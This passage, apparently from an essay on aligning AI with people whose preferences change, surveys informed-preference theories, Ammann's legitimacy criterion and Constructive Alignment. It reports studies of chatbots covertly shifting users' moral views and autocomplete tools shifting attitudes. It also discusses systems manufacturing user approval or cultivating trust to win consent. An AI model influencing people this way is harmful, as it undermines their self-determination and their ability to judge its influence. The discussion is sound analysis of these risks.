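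Energised Diana has no false beliefs to correct, so her case depends on the weights. She shares nearly all of tired Diana's memories and lasting values, which is a good reason to weight each moment of the evening equally. With equal weights, the rule favours nudging her, as real-time reward does. But the rule would also allow tired Diana to give herself more than 45% of the weight, and then she would stay on the couch. Diana has to choose the weights herself if the trainer is to follow hers and not its maker's, and she may choose differently when she is tired.

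## What a person would want if better informed

Influenced Bob may enjoy conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true. A weighted average then includes a preference based on a mistake. A designer could instead ask what Bob would want if the mistake were corrected. Under this proposal, a single better-informed self judges everything, even if the person will never be in that state of mind.

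Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective *privileged reward*:

$$U_{\text{PR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the self whose ratings the designer regards as correct. The formula is the first-self rule with $\theta^*$ in place of $\theta_0$. There may be no policy that could turn the person into this improved self. Carroll and colleagues leave such unreachable selves out of their model and expect including them would require even more value judgements. They accept the objective if the designer picks a good $\theta^*$, but picking one is difficult.

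### Candidates for the improved self

The most modest option is to consider what the person would want with better information. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives the example of a thirsty man who would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) describes the general view, which it rejects, as tying a person's well-being to "the preferences we would have if we were fully informed". In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a procedure in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments, and the desires that survive count as rational.

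Firth's *ideal observer*, from 1952, is a different figure, who knows every non-ethical fact, imagines all of them vividly and is impartial. For Firth, to call an act right is to say that any such observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Brandt used a similar figure in 1959 as a standard for moral judgements. The observer would know that Alice is fond of long dinners but need not share her fondness, so he seems better placed to say whether ordering her fast food is right than to say what she wants.

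The most ambitious candidate is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Much of the proposal concerns agreement between people, but most of its method also applies to one person.

Yudkowsky separates a person's *decision* from their *volition*. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, mistakenly believing the diamond is there, his decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, which contains it. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has not made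 a factual mistake like the one about the boxes.

Three rough measures indicate how far to trust such an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, and *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would agree with a short-distance result as soon as he heard the explanation, but at a long distance he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

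### When the change is only learning

All this works best when a person's aims stay the same and only their beliefs change. A self's rating of an action $a$ can then be split into two parts:

$$EU_\theta(a) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, v(a, x)$$

The probability $p_\theta(x)$ is how likely this self thinks the facts $x$ are. The value $v(a,x)$ is how good the action $a$ would be if $x$ were true. It has no subscript because every self shares the same values.

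Suppose Alice rates the pleasure of eating a burger at 10, and the harm at 50 if she is ill and 0 if she is well. She thinks she has a 60% chance of being ill, so the burger is worth $10 - 0.6 \times 50 = -20$ to her. Her doctor then calls to clear up a mix-up over her test results. Her estimate drops to 2%, and the burger is now worth $10 - 0.02 \times 50 = 9$.

Her second request is better evidence of what she wanted all along, and an assistant can treat it that way. Under UD, the worried Alice could have vetoed the burger with her −20. The improved self uses the values both Alices share and the best available probabilities, so they have nothing left to disagree about.

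The later request isn't better just because it is later. If Alice had changed her mind after reading a forged test result, her earlier request would be the better guide. The assistant also has to separate Alice's beliefs from her values, which a DR-MDP does not do.

Knowing a person's volition doesn't settle how to help, either. Yudkowsky points out that a friend could open both boxes, quietly move the diamond, advise Fred to take box B, or let him learn from his mistake. The first three get Fred the diamond, but he might resent some of them.

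### When the facts run out

If Alice's values have really changed, through drift, choice or a transformative experience, she and her earlier self could read the same medical file and still disagree about whether dinners with friends matter more than living longer.

The question "What would Alice want if she were fully informed?" then has two answers, one for each self. Write $I(\theta)$ for the improved version of a self $\theta$. If $I(\theta_1)$ and $I(\theta_2)$ have the same preferences, improvement has resolved the conflict. If not, the designer has to decide which Alice to improve, which is close to the original problem. The designer could average the improved selves or give each a veto. Improvement would remove the disagreements due to error, but the remaining ones would raise the same problems with weights and vetoes as before. Tan and colleagues take genuine value change as a reason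 to look for standards in an assistant's social role instead.

A single Alice can also be torn between choices. With complete knowledge of medicine and friendship, she would know what she gives up with each choice, but not how many dinners a year of life is worth. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the general point that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself show what ought to be done.

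### The order in which things are learned

Even one starting self can lead to several improved selves. Suppose Omar cares equally about music and rowing, and will spend a month on each before choosing between them. Let $m$ be the share of his concern that goes to music, so $m$ starts at 0.5. In the first month, $m$ moves halfway towards 1 if he is trying music, or halfway towards 0 if he is trying rowing. By the second month his tastes are a little more fixed, and $m$ moves only a quarter of the way.

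| | Start | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music first | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Rowing first | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Both Omars have had the same experiences, but one prefers music and the other prefers rowing, so "what Omar would want if he had tried both" doesn't identify a single preference.

When people learn facts well, the order in which they learn them doesn't affect what they end up believing. Alice's 60% probability of being ill is the same as odds of 3 to 2. If one finding multiplies those odds by 1/5 and another by 1/2, she ends up at 3 to 20 whichever comes first. So if the order changes the result, something other than sound learning has happened. Designers can use this to test whether an extrapolation has stopped correcting beliefs and started forming values, but the test is only partial, because some changes of value would also come out the same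 in any order.

Averaging over the possible orders returns Omar to 0.5, where he started, so it may be better to accept that there is no answer. In a comment on gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate over informed preferences, a reader compares the question to baldness, which is a useful idea even though some cases are unclear. If some informed Omars recommend music and others rowing, the two lives may be incomparable. Yudkowsky would treat the case as spread and have the AI leave Omar's options open. That is sensible, but an assistant that manages Omar's calendar still has to put one of the months first.

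### Whether one mind could hold it all

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind full information as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in how each possible life would look to the person leading it. Norlin (1995), in a review, sets out Rosati's argument that nobody could occupy this point of view. A person must already have a certain character to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and a different character to fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

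In gwern's outline of Sobel's objection, the ideal self has to live the lives to learn what they are like, because some experiences are what Paul calls epistemically transformative. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who has spent forty years in a city, for example, can't then experience a village as a lifelong villager does. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may reach a different verdict in each, and there is no obvious way to combine the verdicts.

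Several replies lower the standard that the informed person must meet. Norlin thinks Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require the person to know everything about the options, and that a theory requiring only what the person is capable of knowing might survive. *Against utilitarianism* also describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument needs a judge who never errs, a standard no ethical system could meet.

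These replies seem good enough for the burger case, since Alice needs one fact and can learn it without becoming a different person. They help less with parenthood or emigration, where part of the missing information is what it is like to have different values. The reply that lets the judge make mistakes also assumes that a correct ranking exists.

Rosati also argues that even if the ideal self were possible, a person might have no reason to care what it wants. Suppose a woman without empathy hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her ideal self would need empathy to understand what this does to them, and would then want her to stop, but it is unclear why she should care. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants one.

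Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motives. This reply gives the woman a reason to listen only if she wishes she were kinder.

The ideal self can also lack something the real person has. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limits that full information removes help shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". For example, an ideal self who never gets tired may not know the value of an evening on the couch.

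### Who decides what counts as an improvement

Definitions of an ideal self usually include full information, rational reflection, time to think and freedom from pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and some evidence suggests that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A designer who asks what Alice would want when calm is already favoring her calm preferences over her emotional ones.

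Yudkowsky accepts something like this, since his dynamic, the procedure that works out a person's volition, counts only the desires that the person would want it to count. But the person's wishes about extrapolation can also be confused or badly informed, and nothing can correct them if the actual person's wishes are decisive. Using the improved person's wishes instead is circular, because the designer would need to know who the improved person is before choosing how to improve anyone.

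Requiring the improved self to approve of the process doesn't help much, because influenced Bob would probably say that the forums opened his eyes. A more promising method is to proceed in small steps, with the person approving each one before taking it. This rules out sudden conversions, though many small steps can still lead somewhere the person would have refused to go at the start.

Another question is why anyone should improve the judge. *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who compares the judge to a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right. Likewise, if a person's preferences make things good for them, it is unclear what an improved preference is supposed to get right.

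The answer is easy for Fred and the boxes, because the diamond is in box B whatever he thinks. That justifies correcting his beliefs, but not giving him extra empathy or calm. A designer could justify those by holding that some things are good independently of what anyone wants. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher James Griffin, namely that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. The ideal self would then be a way to detect value, but the designer would need an independent idea of value to know whether it worked.

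### Acting for someone nobody can ask

A designer can ask conspiracy theorists what Bob would want if he were influenced to think like them, but nobody can ask a fully informed Bob what he would want. The system has only its own prediction, and if that prediction happens to suit the company that built the system, Bob cannot check it against what his informed self would say.

Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, a person's disagreement should stand once they have heard the argument. If Fred has heard it and still disagrees, a politician who claims to serve Fred's volition over his protests shouldn't be believed. Yudkowsky exempts children, and he thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions. Even for a superintelligence, he wants the wishes of people's unimaginably distant selves to count much more toward preventing actions than toward directing them. If those selves would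 probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes, but hardly a reason to fill their lives with cheesecake.

Another advantage of extrapolating only a short distance from what a person currently knows is that a designer can test the result. If an assistant predicts that Alice would want the burger once she knew about the mix-up, it can tell her about the mix-up and see whether she wants it.

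Privileged reward has none of these restraints, so it can lead a system to influence people in ways they dislike. Carroll and colleagues use Derek as an example again. If the designer privileges his ambitious self, the system pushes him into poetry, as it did under the first-self rule. More information won't change that self's mind, because he already accepts that poetry may not make him happy.

The actual person may also object from the beginning. A drinker's improved self might want the assistant to bring up his drinking every evening, while the man himself dreads it. Under this criterion, his dread counts only as much as the improved self thinks it should. The improved self might rate nagging very low, but a designer who counted on that would be relying on a guess about someone who doesn't exist. A separate limit on worsening people's beliefs would stop the assistant from lying to the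 drinker, but not from nagging him.

### Bob and Diana

The result for influenced Bob depends on why he likes the theories. Suppose that $c$ of the 100 points he gives exposure come from the company of other believers, and the remaining $100-c$ from hearing what he takes to be the truth. He rates inaction −100 because he would miss both. Once he learns that the theories are false, the $100-c$ part changes sign in each rating, so exposure is worth $c - (100-c) = 2c - 100$ and inaction is worth $100 - 2c$.

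If $c$ is below 50, the informed version of influenced Bob agrees with natural Bob, and the system should leave Bob alone. If the system first meets Bob as a believer, it should stop the exposure, whereas Pettigrew's average tended to keep him a believer. This result, the proposal's best, assumes that the theories are false, that the designers are entitled to rely on this when Bob denies it, and that he cares more about truth than about company. If $c$ is above 50, the informed version of influenced Bob would rather keep his friends and put up with the false theories, and the designers have to choose which Bob to improve.

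Diana may be wrong about tonight's workout even though she has no false beliefs about exercise in general. Suppose tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 because she dislikes being pushed, which subtracts $d$ points, and expects the workout to feel awful. If it would actually feel good, and she would rate that at 60, her informed rating of a nudge is $60 - d$. If $d$ is below 50, this is higher than the 10 she gives to being left alone, so the two Dianas agree and the trainer should nudge her.

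If tired Diana mostly hates being pushed, she and energised Diana will still disagree when both are fully informed. A designer who asks what Diana would want when rested will get energised Diana's answer, and the trainer will nudge her. Under Yudkowsky's rule for humans, the trainer could remind tired Diana how she felt after her last workout, but would have to drop the subject if she still refused. To overrule her, the designers must treat her tiredness as a defect in her judgement, like Bob's false belief, although she has made no mistake they could point out to her.

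## Self-determination as the test of a legitimate change

If neither Diana has made a mistake, correcting mistakes can't settle which of them the trainer should follow. A designer could look at how she gets from one self to the other instead of comparing the two. Nora Ammann (2023) takes this approach in *Premise one* and the essays that followed it. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, which introduces the essays, states her conclusion that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She rests it on three premises: people's values can change, some changes are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems increasingly affect how values change.

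### Values that could have gone another way

Ammann says that people's values change when they replace a value, add one or refine one. Someone can replace a value by giving up meat after changing their mind about the moral status of animals. Someone who already values courage can come to value compassion too. A person can also refine their idea of honesty from not saying false things to not misleading anyone. In each case, it must have been possible for the person's values to develop differently. For example, a child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist or to want a strong state that keeps the peace. If only one of these outcomes had ever been possible, growing up would merely have brought out a value the child already had.

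Her main argument for the premise is that nobody begins life with a complete picture of the world, so people keep encountering things they have no attitude towards. To form an attitude, they sometimes have to acquire a new value.

A sceptic can answer that only shallow values change, and that someone who learns to love poetry has merely found a new source of pleasure. Ammann replies that one can invent a deeper, fixed value behind any change, so this account would fit any change without explaining it. One of her readers says that people's deepest values are the ones they do not want changed, and that alignment need only serve those. But the reader admits that people are bad at telling their deepest values from the rest. A system that set out to alter only the shallow ones could easily alter the deepest ones too.

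### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann borrows the word *legitimacy* from political philosophy and applies it to how a change came about. An election, for example, can be legitimate even if the voters choose badly. She avoids asking whether the new values are better than the old ones, because the change also alters the standards a person would use to answer.

In one example of a legitimate change, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and eventually loves the music. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like Daniel's *proleptic*, meaning that they rest on a value the person only partly grasps so far. In a contrasting example, Elsa also comes to love jazz, but in a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs on its members.

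Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so the difference must lie in how they got it. Ammann attributes it to the degree of *self-determination*, meaning how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then took away most of her control.

Finley's case is less clear. A recommender system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley didn't seek out jazz either. The company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, which may also have exploited compulsive habits. Ammann sees both legitimate and illegitimate elements in this change, and she presents self-determination as only a starting point for a theory of legitimacy. Many ordinary changes in preferences are similar. People who join a new circle of friends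 tend to absorb its values without deciding to, and people rarely object to this.

### How far AI systems move people

In 2023, the premise that AI systems affect people's values rested largely on evidence from recommender systems and on expectations about more capable AI. Experiments have since tested this premise with language models.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

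| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts lasted, though their apparent growth over the two weeks was not statistically significant. A more serious worry is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate again. The neutral conversations are a weak check for this drift because their ratings began near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is trying to persuade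 them and still like that person.

In a larger study, AI shifted people's attitudes without a conversation. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested questions with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The questions included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported the study's publication in March 2026. People's attitudes moved towards the tool's side by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among those who did not accept its suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants thought the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The Transmitter reports that neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing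 afterwards affected the shift.

These results support the premise for moderate shifts in moral and political judgements, but they provide less evidence about what a person cares about most. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI's persuasiveness varied substantially across studies. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes AI agents' power to reshape preferences as still poorly understood.

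A company also has a motive to use this power. It can predict its customers better by improving its model of them or by steering them towards its predictions. Ammann expects steering to make people's values simpler, because predictable customers are profitable. A reader objected that most recommenders only optimise for the next click, and that clickbait can make people less predictable later. Ammann agrees that the pressure comes from prediction together with the commercial setting.

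### Preventing a change as a harm

It is less obvious that a system wrongs anyone by keeping their values as they are. Ammann asks the reader to imagine a society that systematically stops people from taking up pursuits like Daniel's. Most people would call it authoritarian, since it exercises arbitrary power over its members and denies them a say in what their lives will be like. Adapting an argument from John Stuart Mill, she adds that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

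A system can obstruct change without anyone intending it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value collapse* for what can happen when people turn a value into an explicit measure. Students who watch their grades may stop noticing whether they are still curious, and then they can't tell what the grades leave out. In Ammann's example of a hiring process, someone reading applications might realise halfway through that the job needs a different sort of person. A system that scores applicants against fixed criteria would keep applying them, more efficiently than any human. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit George's known tastes could likewise keep him from anything that would change them. Lock-in under the first-self rule is the same harm, except that the system has a stronger incentive to cause it.

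The duty not to prevent change needs some limit, however. Every recommendation leaves something out, and an assistant that never mentions jazz to George has hardly restricted his freedom. The complaint that it prevents change is stronger if he relies on the assistant for nearly everything he reads, or if it steers him back to his existing tastes whenever he explores something else.

### What to look for in a case

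Ammann offers no checklist, but two questions come directly from her examples. The other three are additions that make the criterion easier to apply.

- **Did the person choose the process and take an active part in it?** This is Ammann's. Daniel did, and Finley mostly watched.
- **Could they resist or leave?** This is also hers. The cost of leaving matters as well as the permission to leave. *When History Overrides Intent* mentions AI companions that keep people talking by making emotional appeals when they say goodbye.
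- **Did they know that something was influencing them, and in which direction?** This is an addition. The people who wrote with the biased autocomplete mostly did not.
- **Did they get reasons that they could check?** This is an addition too. It separates a teacher from a hypnotist.
- **Can they go back?** This is the last addition. Ammann asks about control while the change is happening. Reversibility can't be a strict requirement, because nobody can undo becoming a parent, but an irreversible change calls for more confidence about the other answers.

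In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions.

Awareness by itself is a poor safeguard. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers compared their own paragraphs with an AI system's versions. Some first had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, 57.8% strictly preferred the AI version to their own, and none of the warnings reliably changed that share. Writers who saw a warning may have ignored it or decided that clearer prose was worth some distortion. Only the second would be an exercise of self-determination, and the experiment doesn't show which happened.

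### Where the test comes under strain

#### Contracts with a later self

Suppose someone offers a pacifist a million dollars for every pill he takes, and each pill makes him slightly more willing to kill. Taking one pill will make him more willing to take another, so he first signs a contract that limits him to one. A reader who raises a similar case with Ammann is unsure whether the arrangement is legitimate. The man determined his own future when he signed, but his later self can no longer change course. Self-determination seems to require that he be able both to commit himself and to change his mind later, and in this case he can't do both.

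Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food has the same structure. A cancellation period might help. If Alice had to give a day's notice to withdraw the instruction, she couldn't get fast food tonight just because she was hungry, but she would only have to wait a day if her values had really changed. This works less well when stopping is itself harmful. Another reader compares some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous.

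#### Upbringing

Children don't direct their own upbringing, and they have few settled values to direct it by. If a legitimate change required control over the process, no upbringing could be legitimate. Ammann leaves parenting and education for later work. One repair would be to look for control after the change instead of during it, by asking whether an upbringing leaves the child able to question it as an adult. A talking toy that teaches a four-year-old to read would pass, because reading will help her revise whatever else she has learned, but a toy that teaches her to feel guilty for putting it down would fail. The second toy is plausible, since Teng and colleagues mention warnings about AI toys that hold emotionally manipulative conversations with children.

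#### Free choices under bad conditions

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined *adaptive preferences*, which form when people's wants adjust to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so he comes to believe they are sour and stops wanting them. He neither chooses this change nor notices it, and Elster contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what is available.

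A harder case for Ammann is a person who does notice. Suppose a man in a remote town has nobody to talk to, so he tries an AI companion. He knows what it is and could stop at any time, and after a year he prefers it to human company. He directed the whole process, but he might never have started if he had had a friendly neighbour. A test based only on the process doesn't account for how poor his options were at the start.

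It would be rash to disregard his preference for that reason. Most people's wants are partly shaped by their circumstances, and a system that discounted adapted wants would discount those of poor and isolated people most. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational if the person endorses them on reflection. A gentler approach is to make the missing option available and see whether the preference changes. An assistant could tell the man that a chess club has opened nearby. If he would still rather stay at home, the assistant has better grounds for taking him at his word.

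#### True but one-sided

Suppose there are ten considerations about some policy, five in favour and five against, all true and equally strong. Each one in favour multiplies a listener's odds of supporting the policy by 1.5, and each one against divides them by 1.5. A listener who starts at 50% and hears all ten ends at 50%. If an assistant mentions only the five in favour, the odds rise to $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

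The assistant has told no lies, and the listener can check every reason and leave at any time. She could discount the reasons if she knew how the assistant had selected them, but the autocomplete experiments suggest that people don't do this reliably even after a warning. So the question about reasons must also cover those the assistant left out. Lawyers are allowed to be one-sided because the other side also gets to speak, but in a conversation with an assistant there is usually no one to present the other side.

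### Equal persuasive power

To correct this imbalance, *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, an online post, proposes that a superintelligent system supply accurate facts and valid inferences but leave the choice of values to the user. When the two discuss values, the system should change its mind about as often as the user does. If users changed theirs in 10% of such discussions, the system should too. A commenter thought this would amount to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The post's author disagrees, because the system would never predict a person's future values or act on them in place of the present ones.

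The chatbot that argued with Teng's participants would fail this standard because it was instructed which way to push and had no view of its own to give up. A system could also meet the standard too easily, by conceding a point and forgetting the concession before the next conversation. Scale also matters, because an assistant with a million users, each with a 10% chance of adopting its view, would gain about 100,000 adherents. Its users push it in many different directions, so much of their influence on it cancels out.

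Equal odds are also a strange target when one side has the better arguments, since a defender of slavery shouldn't win half the time. And designers have good reasons to build systems that users can't talk out of their principles, such as refusing to help poison someone. The post allows that manipulation might be justified against extremely dangerous values but leaves that for another discussion. It seems more defensible to require only that both sides have an equal chance to make their case and that the better case can win. An assistant that has argued for one view could then have to present the best argument against it.

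### Changes that pass

Ammann's criterion, which tests the process of change, can allow influence that UD forbids. UD forbids tutoring if even one possible version of the pupil would resent and veto it, though that version may never exist. Under Ammann's criterion, it matters whether the actual pupil wants to learn, gets reasons and can object. The criterion can also forbid influence that UD allows. Every possible version of Charlie approves of the system that frightens him into drinking more water, but using his anxiety to influence him is a poor way to let him determine his own values.

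Ammann accepts that her criterion rules out some good results. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button worked by a process that each person could legitimately go through. She thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse results. Limits on the size of a change, such as those Kanwal and Tran propose, address a different concern, since a lie can cause a small change and a good book can cause a large one.

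Her criterion separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, but it doesn't weigh the selves before and after a legitimate change. Suppose Derek becomes a poet entirely by his own efforts and then hates the life. The ambitious Derek and the miserable one are both products of a legitimate process, and an assistant he asks for encouragement still needs to know how much each counts. *Choosing for Changing Selves* gives weights to different selves but has no test of how a self came about, so the two proposals could be combined.

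A preference may still deserve weight even if it came from an illegitimate change. Elsa now loves jazz, even though a cult gave her the taste. If she asks an assistant for concert tickets, it would be odd to refuse for that reason. Removing the taste without her consent would be a second illegitimate change. Ignoring her new preference makes more sense when the request would tie her closer to the cult, or when whoever caused the change stands to gain from it.

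### Bob and Diana

Natural Bob does not choose to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he has no control over what follows, so the change is illegitimate and the system should leave him alone. The change would be legitimate if he went looking for the theories, read the objections to them and could stop whenever he liked. Legitimacy would then be no reason for the system to obstruct him, even if his ratings ended up exactly the same and no matter how false the theories were.

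If Bob is already a believer when the system first encounters him, what it should do depends on how he became one. If his feed converted him against his wishes, he has a weak claim to more of the same content. Since he recovers when the exposure stops, continuing it would also keep him from changing back. If he reached his beliefs by his own efforts and asks for more, Ammann's criterion gives the system no clear reason to refuse.

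Diana's trainer may nudge her if she hired it, knows what it is for and can turn it off, but not if her employer imposed it. This test gives the verdicts most people expect for both Diana and Bob. But Diana will turn the trainer off when she is tired, which is exactly when she wanted its help when she hired it. If the trainer ignores the off switch, she is in the same position as the man bound by his contract. Her tired and energised preferences both arose legitimately, so their histories don't settle which should count on a given evening. A trainer that nudges her once and then accepts a refusal would leave her in control, but she probably wouldn't exercise.

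## Limits on how far a system may change a person

A test based on self-determination requires someone to examine how each change came about, which is hard when an assistant has millions of users and changes most of them only slightly. Kanwal and Tran propose a rule that depends less on individual histories. Under their rule, a system should try to improve a person's life, but only within set limits on how it changes the person.

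The proposal, called *Constructive Alignment*, borrows its form from control theory, the mathematics of steering a process as it changes. It doesn't aim to stop AI systems from influencing people, which its proponents consider implausible. Societies already shape preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and efforts to reduce smoking.

### Preferences in layers

Kanwal and Tran base their proposal on the idea that preferences have layers, change over time and form through interaction. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, lasting commitments about who one is, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. All four can be active at once. A father may want to sleep in, aim to earn more, think of himself as a good parent and value security, and these may favor different plans for Saturday.

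Acting on a preference can also change it. After people choose between two things, they often like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preference was weak. Even asking what someone prefers can affect the answer. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when the description gave its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the odds were the same. A system that keeps checking what its user wants may therefore help form those wants.

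### What the model tracks

At each step $t$, the model contains five things:

- $x_t$ is the state of the world, including the person's circumstances.
- $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences, in all their layers.
- $b_t$ is the person's beliefs about the world.
- $a_t$ is the system's action.
- $m_t$ is the *interaction structure*: how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input.

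How likely each next combination of world, preferences and beliefs is depends on all five:

$$P(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1} \mid a_t, m_t, b_t, \theta_t, x_t)$$

In a DR-MDP, $\theta$ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Giving beliefs their own variable lets a designer treat a lie differently from a change of taste. Separating $m_t$ from $a_t$ helps assign responsibility. In a video app, for instance, the trained system picks the next video, but the company decides whether it plays automatically.

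The system can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, so it has to infer them from what people do and say. It also has to estimate its goal, the person's true experienced well-being over a whole course of events $\tau$, which Kanwal and Tran write as $R^\star(\tau)$. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected well-being according to its estimate $\widehat{R}^\star$, among those that respect five limits.

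### Agreement between layers

The limit on *inner coherence* is meant to stop a system from setting a person's layers against each other. Let $D_{\text{coh}}$ measure how much the layers disagree about what to do at a given moment. The policy passes if the total stays within a tolerance:

$$J_{\text{coh}}(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, x_t, b_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

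The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can make distant conflicts count for less.

Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support his family and ends up with too little time for them. Suppose he would take an extra shift 90% of the time if he acted only on his practical goals, and 20% of the time if he acted only on his commitment to his family. One measure they suggest for comparing two such layers of preference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the layers agree completely and 1 when they never lead to the same action. In this example it is about 0.40.

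An assistant could help him find a job with better hours, so that both layers favour the extra shift 20% of the time. Or it could persuade him that his family matters less than he thought, so that both favour it 90% of the time. The disagreement is zero in both cases. Kanwal and Tran clearly mean the first case, since they describe revising a goal so that it supports the deeper commitment. But the measure is symmetric, so it doesn't show which layer changed.

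The formula also counts conflict that the system did nothing to cause. A man who was torn before he used the system might exceed the tolerance under every policy, including inaction. Subtracting the conflict he would have had anyway would fix this. It would be harder to allow useful conflict, such as the discomfort of someone who starts to doubt that eating meat is right but hasn't yet changed their habits.

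Another gap is that the limit applies to what actually happens, which nobody knows when choosing a policy. A designer would have to decide whether the limit must hold in every possible case, on average, or with some probability such as 95%.

### Endorsement by the final self

*Reflective endorsement* is the limit on regret. At the end of the period, the person judges everything that happened by the preferences they then have:

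$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

$D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if the final self thinks a readily available change to the course of events would have been better.

Using endorsement as a limit has the same weakness as the last-self objective, because a system can produce a self who approves. It is still somewhat better than using endorsement as the objective, because a system gains nothing from more approval than the limit requires and so has no incentive to keep increasing it. But whenever a person's regret would rule out a policy that serves the system's objective, the system has an incentive to remove the regret.

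Resources' *Preferences as policy instrument adrift without a compass* describes a close parallel in environmental economics. Suppose 60 tons of emissions is the best level given how much people care about the environment. A government that could adjust preferences precisely could make people care less until 100 tons became the best level. By changing people's standards, it could make any target right by those standards, so they could no longer help it choose one.

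A system can change a person without appearing to coerce them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes an assistant that learns to build emotional rapport because trusting users are easier to help. The users then agree to things they would never have accepted without that relationship. They consent, and they might well endorse the results later, but their consent depends on trust that the system cultivated.

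The answer also depends on when the person judges the change. Someone might be grateful to a strict language tutor after a year but not after a week. Kanwal and Tran mention asking for endorsement over a period instead, but say they chose a single date for simplicity. A longer period would catch approval that fades, but not approval that the system keeps renewing. Also asking the self that the person would have become without the system would guard against manufactured approval, but the rule would then need the consent of more than one self, and any of them could again veto the change.

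### The influence budget

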